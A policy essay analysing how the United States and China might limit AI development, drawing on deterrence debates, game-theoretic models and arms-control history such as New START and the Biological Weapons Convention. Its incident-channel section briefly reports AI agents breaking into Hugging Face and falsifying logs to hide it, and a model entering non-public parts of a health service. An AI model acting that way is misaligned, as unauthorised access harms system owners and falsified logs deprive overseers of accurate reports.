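Critics of MAIM focus on what would trigger sabotage. Radar can show an incoming missile, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step China should treat as going too far. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a huge fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human researchers. They say that in most projections this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to interfere. They also argue that a vague red line can work. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

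The power grid is a poor comparison because everyone would notice a blackout, whereas the share of a company's research done by AI can rise gradually without outsiders noticing. MIRI's essay adds that a red line at fully automated research leaves little margin for error. It also points out that the plan is circular, because a state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It proposes drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which are easier to monitor.

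Sabotage also requires a vulnerable target. Wildeford and Delaney argue that developers could spread training across many sites, hide some of them, or rebuild after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's frontier projects vulnerable because they use billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

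Intelligence analysts could raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and wrongly concluding that it was racing. Analysts could also overlook a better algorithm. Senior American officials said that DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 had surprised them. Better spying would reduce both kinds of mistake, but a spy who can judge how far a project has got may also be able to steal from it.

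A state that fears sabotage will try to protect its AI projects, which could make the threat more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects become safe from covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles remains, and that this threat is unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation. Each state would then have to promise to leave its most valuable technology open to attack by its main rival, and that promise would be at least as hard to keep as a limit on AI.

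Any attack might start a war. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the country might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk such a response, in which case their threat of sabotage wouldn't be credible. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but he considers missile strikes the most dangerous option, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

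Yang and Zhang argue in *防止一场人工智能世界大战* ("Preventing an AI World War") that the United States and China may be unable to tell whether harm from an AI-assisted cyberattack was deliberate. A government could then retaliate for an accident, or a real attacker could escape blame. The danger would be greatest in a crisis, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

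Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that states would have reasons to attack each other's projects anyway, and that agreed red lines and inspections would make those attacks less likely. This is a fair answer if the alternative is an uncontrolled race. But if two governments could agree on red lines and inspections, they could also use them to decide when to restart their own programmes, which would usually be less dangerous than attacking each other. The case for sabotage is stronger when a race would be too dangerous to rejoin.

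Two RAND proposals from 2026 are meant to make an attack or a breakout less rewarding. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single step would let one country dominate the other. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while the United States keeps up in AI, disperses and protects its data centres, and makes its infrastructure harder to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

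Resilience could support a limit, although neither proposal is a plan for enforcing one. In the repeated game, again with a δ of 0.9, restraint is the better choice as long as the chance of a decisive lead is no higher than 16 per cent. Cutting the value of that lead from 10 to 5 raises this ceiling to 36 per cent. Even the severe trade penalty raised it only to 24 per cent. However, hidden and scattered data centres are also harder for inspectors to count.

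### Locks built into chips

Hardware that blocks forbidden work would prevent breaches instead of punishing them. Aarne and Petrie describe a security processor attached to each AI chip that could either report what the chip was doing or block forbidden work. Under an agreement that relies only on reporting, each state can still break the limits, but the other will find out and can resume the restricted work too. Under one that also uses blocking, every chip enforces a shared set of rules, which can change only when all or most of the members approve with digital signatures.

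Blocking looks safer because a government can't quit suddenly. It would have to make new chips without locks, which would give the others time to react. But a state that secretly found a flaw in the locks might be able to unlock a huge number of chips at once. It could then keep its rival bound by the rules by refusing to approve any change to them.

Aarne and Petrie compare the two agreements with a simple model. Mutual restraint is worth 1 to each state and winning the race is worth W, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If one state defects, the other finds out and races too. The race ends in catastrophe with probability x, and otherwise the first to defect wins with probability y. Restraint is the better choice if

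W(1 − x)y < 1.

They consider a W of up to 1.5 and an x of at least 10 per cent reasonable. They base the figure for x partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. With W at 1.5 and x at 10 per cent, the agreement is stable as long as the first to defect has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. The table applies the same formula to other values.

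| Value of winning (W) | Limit on y if x = 10% | Limit on y if x = 30% | Limit on y if x = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | None |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | 100% |
| 4 | 28% | 36% | 50% |

When x is above 1 − 1/W, neither state gains by defecting, however good its chance of winning. (The paper prints this threshold as 1/W, which doesn't follow from its own inequality.)

Aarne and Petrie think that agreements that rely only on verification may be more stable, because the other side can respond as soon as it detects a breach. That keeps y close to 50 per cent. With locks, y could be higher, because the other side would respond more slowly. An agreement without locks also leaves both countries with many unrestricted chips, so its collapse could set off a faster and more dangerous race. This risk raises x and makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes the outcome worse if either country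 cheats anyway.

Locks would be better if a state could gain a decisive lead within a few hours of breaking the rules, before anyone could respond. Aarne and Petrie don't find that very plausible at present.

The result is only as reliable as the value chosen for W. The table's bottom row describes a government that values a decisive lead at 10 and mutual restraint at 2.5. Such a government would break the agreement even without a head start if it saw a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74 per cent limit would fall to 68 per cent.

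A country that is already ahead may not want to join. With a W of 1.5 and an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would prefer the agreement only if it believed the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent. Below that, the other side would have to offer it something extra.

Aarne and Petrie also discuss chips that stop working unless a government keeps renewing their licences. Withholding renewal could shut down chips that a state claimed to have lost. If the exporting country controlled the licences, it could also cut off chips it had already sold, which would make an embargo a faster penalty. China would have good reason to refuse chips that the United States could switch off.

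### Penalties already in force

A penalty deters cheating only if a state can avoid it by complying. Suppose American chip controls lower China's payoff by 0.3 whatever it does. T, C and P all fall by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change and monitors still need a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time. If Washington instead lifted the controls while China complied and restored them when it caught a breach, the required chance would fall to 28 per cent.

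The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, for reasons unrelated to a shared limit on AI. Because these controls are already in place, it can only threaten to tighten them, and the stricter they are, the less room it has to do so. Relaxing them would give it more leverage, but China could keep any chips it bought in the meantime, which would shorten the response window if it later cheated. China would also need to believe that the controls would stay relaxed while it complied, even during a dispute over Taiwan.

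Tariffs have the same problem when a government already imposes them to protect its own industries, and a country that is still racing can't threaten to resume racing. Sabotage can also fail as a threat, because a state that expects it whether or not it complies gains no reason to comply. MIRI's essay describes tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace.

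Rented compute avoids part of this problem. Washington could let Chinese companies use more chips in data centres outside China for as long as China kept to the limit, and withdraw access as soon as it found a breach. China would immediately lose something useful and would have no extra chips to race with. But its companies would have to work on computers that American officials might be able to monitor, so Beijing might not value this access much.

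## What happened when rivals tried each way before?

Rival states limited dangerous weapons long before AI, sometimes by treaty and sometimes by matching promises. It helps to sort the cases by whether the commitment was binding under international law and whether inspectors checked compliance on site.

| Commitment | Binding? | Inspected? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | No | No | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States followed |
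| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92 | No | No | Both sides withdrew thousands of weapons, but Washington later said Russia hadn't finished |
| US–China understanding on commercial cyber theft, 2015 | No | No | Washington accused China of breaking it in 2018 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | No | Yes | The United States left in 2018, and Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | No | The Soviet Union broke it in secret from the start |
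| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Until 2001 | Washington accused Russia of a breach in 2014 and left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Yes | Until 2020 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |

Seven cases can't settle much, because they differ in many other ways. New START is the most useful case because its inspections stopped first and its legal force ended later, while the two states and the weapons stayed the same.

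### Promises with neither legal force nor inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 100 nuclear tests in 1958. That autumn they and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. President Eisenhower announced the American halt on the understanding that the Soviet Union would stop too, but the countries signed no agreement. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, but the United States kept its halt in place, and neither country tested again for 34 months.

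Each side could detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere from far away. Small underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to settle the doubtful cases, but the Soviet Union refused. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) attributes the refusal to fear that spying would expose the Soviets' exaggerated claims about their weapons.

The Soviet government announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing and began the next day. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 31 Soviet tests over the next three months (later tallies are higher), including the largest bomb in history. The United States knew at once and set off a small underground explosion in Nevada on 15 September. In his announcement, quoted in Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*, President Kennedy complained that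 Moscow had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". American tests in the atmosphere didn't resume until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet test, partly because Kennedy tried diplomacy first and partly because the United States had prepared less.

The moratorium covered explosions but not preparations, so the Soviet Union could prepare a whole series of tests without violating it. A pause on AI training would have the same gap if it let each side prepare its next training run. In Gan's main example, a pause can't start if restarting takes more than about five months, so an eight-month delay would rule it out.

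According to Burr and Montford (2003), pressure on both sides to test ended the moratorium and shaped the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect for itself. It allowed underground tests, for which the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The treaty is binding but has no inspectors, and its three original parties have kept it, apart from some radioactive leaks from underground tests. Limiting the ban to tests that each side could already detect did more here than another promise would have.

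The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives dealt with tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and take tactical weapons off its ships. About a week later, on 5 October, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev promised much the same, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed Gorbachev's promise for Russia in January 1992.

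The two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. The number is uncertain because nobody could check it. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the two governments never agreed on the data and declared only the proportion of their weapons they would destroy or store. By 2004 American officials were saying publicly that Russia hadn't kept all its promises, but they couldn't prove it, and the United States didn't bring its own weapons back in response.

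Both leaders had good reasons to get rid of these weapons anyway, so this is weaker evidence for reciprocity than it seems. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and neither leader wanted thousands of small warheads to go missing. The American army had also lost most of its use for nuclear artillery when the Warsaw Pact dissolved. Of the four payoffs, T was probably below C for both sides, which is the easy case for reciprocity.

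The understanding on cyber theft involved the same two governments as an AI limit would. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary spying for the state. By then the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies and was threatening sanctions.

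Victims could often see that someone had broken into their networks, but they had to work out who it was and what the stolen files were for. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it linked to China and found that their break-ins fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016. But the fall began in 2014, more than a year before the promise, and Xi was reorganising the Chinese armed forces at the time, so the promise may have caused only part of the drop, or none. In 2018 American officials said China was stealing trade secrets again, and prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers, but China denied the accusations.

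Washington answered with criminal charges and, in a wider trade dispute, tariffs. It didn't retaliate in kind because, by its own account, it had never stolen secrets for its companies and so had no such programme to resume. AI might suit reciprocity better in this respect, because if a Chinese company broke a cap on training, American companies could do the same and would probably be eager to.

### Inspectors without a treaty

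The Iran deal was a political commitment too. The State Department told Congress in 2015 that it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. But it included some of the most intrusive inspections any state had accepted. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It also agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the 90 per cent or so used in weapons, and to keep no more than 300 kg of it. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions.

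Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent a combined total of about 3,000 days a year in Iran. From January 2016, they repeatedly found Iran within the nuclear deal's main limits, apart from two small and brief excesses of heavy water, which some reactors use. President Trump still withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, objecting that it was too weak, that important limits would expire, and that it did not cover Iran's missiles.

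Iran stayed within the limits for another year. From July 2019 it broke them one at a time, announcing each step and offering to reverse it if sanctions relief returned. This resembled a graduated response, but it didn't bring the United States back into the deal. By April 2021 Iran was enriching to 60 per cent, and it had more than 400 kg of that material when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

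The inspections under the Iran nuclear deal worked, but the deal failed because the American government no longer thought Iranian compliance was worth what the United States gave in return. A treaty would have been harder to leave politically, but the Senate of 2015 would almost certainly have rejected one, so the realistic alternative was no deal. For AI, the case suggests that good verification can't protect an agreement from a new president who thinks the terms are bad.

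The deal also had an unusual way around the Security Council veto. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The United States and China could write something similar into an AI agreement. But Russia and China refused to recognise the returned sanctions, and a superpower would find it much easier than Iran to withstand sanctions that many countries ignored.

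### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. It has no inspection body. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that appeared to be a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. It came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States didn't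 believe them but couldn't prove otherwise. Western governments began to grasp the size of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the breach in 1992, after the treaty had been in force for 17 years.

The United States protested but never restarted its own biological weapons programme, which President Nixon had ended in 1969, before the convention existed. It had nuclear weapons and saw little use for biological ones. So neither the treaty nor fear of a Soviet response did much to keep the United States compliant, and the Soviet Union had little reason to fear an American response.

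Secrecy also harmed the side that was complying. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running their own secret programme until he toured their old sites in December 1991 and found nothing. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to prove to him sooner that it was complying.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the second half of the 1990s drafting a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American biotech companies and biodefence research.

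The ban on biological weapons is probably the closest match for a strict cap on training or a ban on AI research. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, it can be small, and satellite images can't show what it is growing. The Soviet record suggests that if Washington and Beijing signed a legal ban on dangerous training with no means of checking it, each would wonder for years whether it was the only one complying.

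### Treaties with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors watched missiles being destroyed, visited bases at short notice, and continuously monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, ten years after the last missile was destroyed, although the ban had no end date.

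American officials say that Russia began testing the 9M729, a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in 2008. By their account, Russia tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and at short range from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Washington publicly accused Russia in 2014 and withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Russia denied the breach throughout and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its missile defence launchers in Romania.

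No comparable dispute arose while the inspections lasted, but that may be due to chance or to better relations in the 1990s. Even if the inspections had continued, inspectors might well have missed the 9M729 tests, because they were entitled to visit only declared sites.

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. According to *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, each country carried out 18 inspections in 2011, the most the treaty allowed in a year. Together they had carried out 328 by the time inspections stopped.

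The inspections were one part of a larger system. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that the United States and Russia collect most of their information with their own satellites and other equipment, then use exchanged data and inspections to confirm it. Every missile had its own identifying code, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new one left the factory at Votkinsk so that American satellites could watch for it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* judged that the system would reveal any breach large enough to matter militarily.

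Both sides halted inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia then refused to restart them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty while promising to keep to the numerical limits. President Putin said he couldn't let Americans into Russian nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). This may have been an excuse, but Coe and Vaynman would also predict his refusal, since inspections are most dangerous to a state whose rival is helping its enemy in a war.

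The United States responded in kind. A fact sheet from the U.S. State Department (2023) describes four countermeasures, which it calls proportionate and reversible. Washington stopped sharing its data and refused Russian inspections, but it kept to the limits and offered to resume its other obligations if Russia did the same. The treaty contained no penalty for this situation, so each side relied on reciprocity while the treaty was still in force.

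| Period | Binding? | Inspected? | What the United States could tell about Russian forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2020 | Yes | Yes | It could check numbers of missiles and sample the warheads on them |
| 2020–February 2026 | Yes | No | It saw no large breach, but from 2022 couldn't confirm the number of warheads |
| Since February 2026 | No | No | It has its own intelligence and Russia's word |

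Losing inspectors left Washington less certain of Russia's compliance. NTI's *The End of New START* reports that the State Department detected no Russian breakout, but couldn't confirm in three consecutive yearly reports that Russia was within the warhead limit. Satellites can count missile silos, but not the warheads on each missile. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) also notes that Russia continued to claim, publicly and privately, that it was keeping to the limits. If Russia did exceed them, it was probably by a small number.

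Any effect of losing legal force is harder to find. Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) argued in January that the expectation of compliance was still shaping what both sides did. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep the limits informally for another year. Trump said it sounded like a good idea but never formally answered, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026), and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, made a clear offer of reciprocity without a treaty or inspections, saying that Russia would keep to the limits for as long as the United States did.

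Neither side is known to have raced ahead before the expiry, even though both had known the date for five years. In theory, a fixed end date should weaken restraint well before it arrives. Perhaps neither saw much to gain from a few hundred extra warheads, or both expected some kind of understanding to follow.

The informal limits look fragile. Liang reports that the day after the expiry, the American under-secretary of state Thomas DiNanno pointed out that the United States could now enlarge its arsenal. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that if Washington started adding warheads, Russia could add them faster. Trump wanted a new treaty instead of an extension, as DW (2026) reported, and wanted it to include China, but Beijing refused. Half a year after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом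 хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"), found no dialogue between Washington and Moscow on the subject. According to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which does not in itself limit their arsenals.

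### Do treaties change what states do?

Famous cases are a poor guide to treaties in general. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the effects of treaties across all fields. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. These covered 53 treaties on trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security.

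Only the trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The others had no measurable benefit on average, and a few may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports the study's finding that, outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, tended to do better. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

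This finding is weaker evidence than it seems against an AI agreement that relies on inspection without penalties. The study covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out INF and New START. "Oversight" also means something much weaker in most of these fields. A human rights committee typically reads reports that governments write about themselves, and no other state changes its own conduct because of what the committee finds. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre would report to a government that could restart its own programme the next day, so in a two-power deal the inspector's findings are part of the enforcement.

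The evidence for the link with enforcement doesn't come from an experiment either. States may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. This selection problem affects nearly every attempt to learn from treaty records.

Suppose that, with or without a treaty, 60 of 100 states would respect some limit and 40 would not. Fifty of the willing states and 10 of the unwilling ones sign a treaty. Compliance is then 83 per cent among members (50 of 60) and 25 per cent among non-members (10 of 40). The treaty seems to have more than tripled compliance, even though it had no effect.

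Political scientists have argued over whether one legal commitment changed how states behaved. Members of the International Monetary Fund can commit not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that states that had made this commitment were more likely to avoid such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the commitment mostly screened states, because those that made it had already been moving in that direction. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accept that selection is a real problem but dispute von Stein's statistics. They also argue that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. That must be right as a matter of logic, but it doesn't show how much any particular treaty constrains them.

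Selection can also make treaties look worse than they are, because governments may negotiate only over their hardest problems.

States' behavior after an agreement ends is a partial test of whether it restrained them. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more nuclear weapons in 1962, after their moratorium ended, than in 1958, so the moratorium had been holding them back. Iran's enrichment after 2019 suggests that the nuclear deal had restrained it too. By contrast, the United States kept its tactical nuclear weapons in storage and its germ laboratories closed even after concluding that the other side was cheating, which suggests that it hadn't wanted them much.

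Two of the most demanding commitments were informal, and neither lasted four years. This fits the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. The INF Treaty was also demanding, because it banned a kind of missile that both parties have fielded since it ended. It was binding and lasted 31 years, with inspections for the first 13. One case can't show whether the binding terms or the inspections mattered, or whether Gorbachev's wish to end the arms race mattered more than both.

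### Which cases resemble AI?

Chips can be counted, much as missiles can. A register of chips with identifying codes, notice before any large shipment and a sample of short-notice visits would resemble New START. That treaty's record is encouraging for a cap on the number of chips or large data centres, because satellites would still supply some evidence if inspections stopped. A cap on training is more like the treaty's warhead limit, because satellites can't show what a data centre is training, just as they can't show how many warheads a missile carries. The United States lost its ability to confirm Russia's compliance with the warhead limit within about two years of the last inspection.

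Russia could also have added warheads to missiles it already had, the kind of breakout Gottemoeller warned about. An AI developer could break a training cap without adding anything, by using chips it was already running.

The larger difference is how much a country could gain from a breach. Both nuclear powers kept submarines at sea that could destroy the other country after any surprise attack, so 50 or even 200 extra warheads would have changed very little. That is why the United States could spend five years arguing about the 9M729 before it left the INF Treaty. In the model of a decisive lead, w was close to zero throughout, and forgiving a breach carried little risk. If w is 15 per cent a year for AI, or if the response window is Gan's 12 months, a country that argued for that long would respond too late. The long lives of INF and New START are therefore weaker evidence about a pause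 on frontier AI than they seem. They may be a decent guide to an agreement on milder limits, where one breach can't decide much.

Most of these agreements also limited things that governments owned. A president can order the navy to unload its nuclear weapons, but AI companies answer to customers and investors and can challenge orders in court. The best precedent for limiting private companies is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants more than 200 times in a normal year, and the industry has tolerated the visits. Even so, American law lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. No member has ever used its right to demand an inspection of a suspected secret site, although the convention makes such demands very hard to block.

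Private ownership makes it less clear who is responsible for a breach. The cyber understanding covered only theft that a government carried out or "knowingly" supported, so each side could blame criminals for any other theft. If an AI limit included the word "knowingly", a government could avoid responsibility by not checking whether its companies were training forbidden models. Without the word, each government would also be responsible for breaches it might honestly have missed. Omitting it seems better because both governments can license and inspect their own developers, but this would lead to more accusations, and the agreement would need to allow some breaches to be forgiven.

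A government could also use a company as cover, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat. Biopreparat's staff could hardly leave, and its secret lasted about 15 years before one of them defected. But engineers at an ordinary AI company change jobs, talk to friends at rival firms and sometimes go to the press, so a secret training run there would probably be exposed sooner. The government could reduce that risk by first moving the engineers somewhere they couldn't quit.

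## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the United States, they had also agreed that people should take part in major military decisions. Neither had accepted any limit on the AI its companies may train.

A state may also keep an agreement without reciprocity. Under parallel self-interest, it does what it would have done without the agreement, whatever the other side does. And some agreements are only talk, because they require so little that a state could hardly break them.

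| Step | What the two sides promised | Could one see the other break it? | What kind of step is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Nothing beyond meeting | Not applicable | Talk |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Parallel self-interest |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | To open a dialogue on AI | Yes | Talk |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | To discuss risks and benefits, and meet again by November | Yes | Talk |
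| Incident channel, September 2026 | To set up a way of reporting serious AI incidents | Sometimes | Possible reciprocity, once it works |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | A person takes part in major military decisions | No | Parallel self-interest on nuclear weapons, otherwise talk |

None of these steps came with a published penalty. If one side broke its word, the other could complain, end talks or retaliate on another issue.

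### Geneva and Lima

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but neither can check whether the other complies. Satellites can't show what software runs in China's nuclear command system, and American inspectors won't get to examine it, so if China handed the decision to a machine, the United States might not find out until a launch.

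That matters less than it would for a compute cap. A leader who lets a machine start a nuclear war gives up the most important decision a leader can make and gains little, even if the rival has kept a person in charge. Each side therefore has good reason to keep this promise whatever the other does. The main exception is a state that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders, because it might see automatic retaliation as insurance. Such a state would probably build the system secretly, so the Lima statement helps least when a state has a strong motive to break it.

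### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi decided to open a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Officials held the first session in the United States in September, alongside trade negotiations. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the session. Both men also handle the trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, a description that gives few details of what was discussed.

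Xi then visited Washington, and the White House published the results on 25 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", meet again by November and create a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, not only for systems that greatly outperform people. Trump said that Xi seemed to like the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", but kept calling the technology artificial intelligence.

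The two governments haven't said publicly what counts as an incident, and experts suggest different thresholds. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the American state broadcaster Voice of America, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and wants both leaders told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

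The choice of threshold could have mattered in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Triolo's threshold would have required Washington to tell Beijing that an American company had lost control of its agents, while Chan's might not have. Neither threshold clearly covers an incident from June, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, because the service was in a third country.

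Triolo says that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and probably technical staff to run the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

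The incident-reporting channel is the step that could most easily become reciprocal. Each side would report its incidents as long as the other did, and stop if it caught the other hiding one. Some hidden incidents would come to light because they damaged computers abroad or someone leaked them.

This would deter hiding only if the channel is worth enough to each side. Suppose a government gains 1 by concealing an incident, and the other side has a 20 per cent chance of finding out and ending the exchange for good. At a discount factor of 0.9, the government has no reason to conceal the incident if the exchange is worth at least 0.56 per period to it. If the chance of discovery is only 5 per cent, the exchange has to be worth about 2.2 per period. These figures come from applying the earlier detection formula to invented stakes. A hotline that the two sides never use in an ordinary year may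 not seem worth that much, unless they think one call could prevent a war. Regular drills and reports of minor incidents would give each side more to lose.

The Chinese side has at least raised the question of penalties. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US–China AI dialogue discuss in November?"), Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the two sides need to decide which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share, and what to do about a side that fails to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that the two countries had left specific problems for November because time was short in September.

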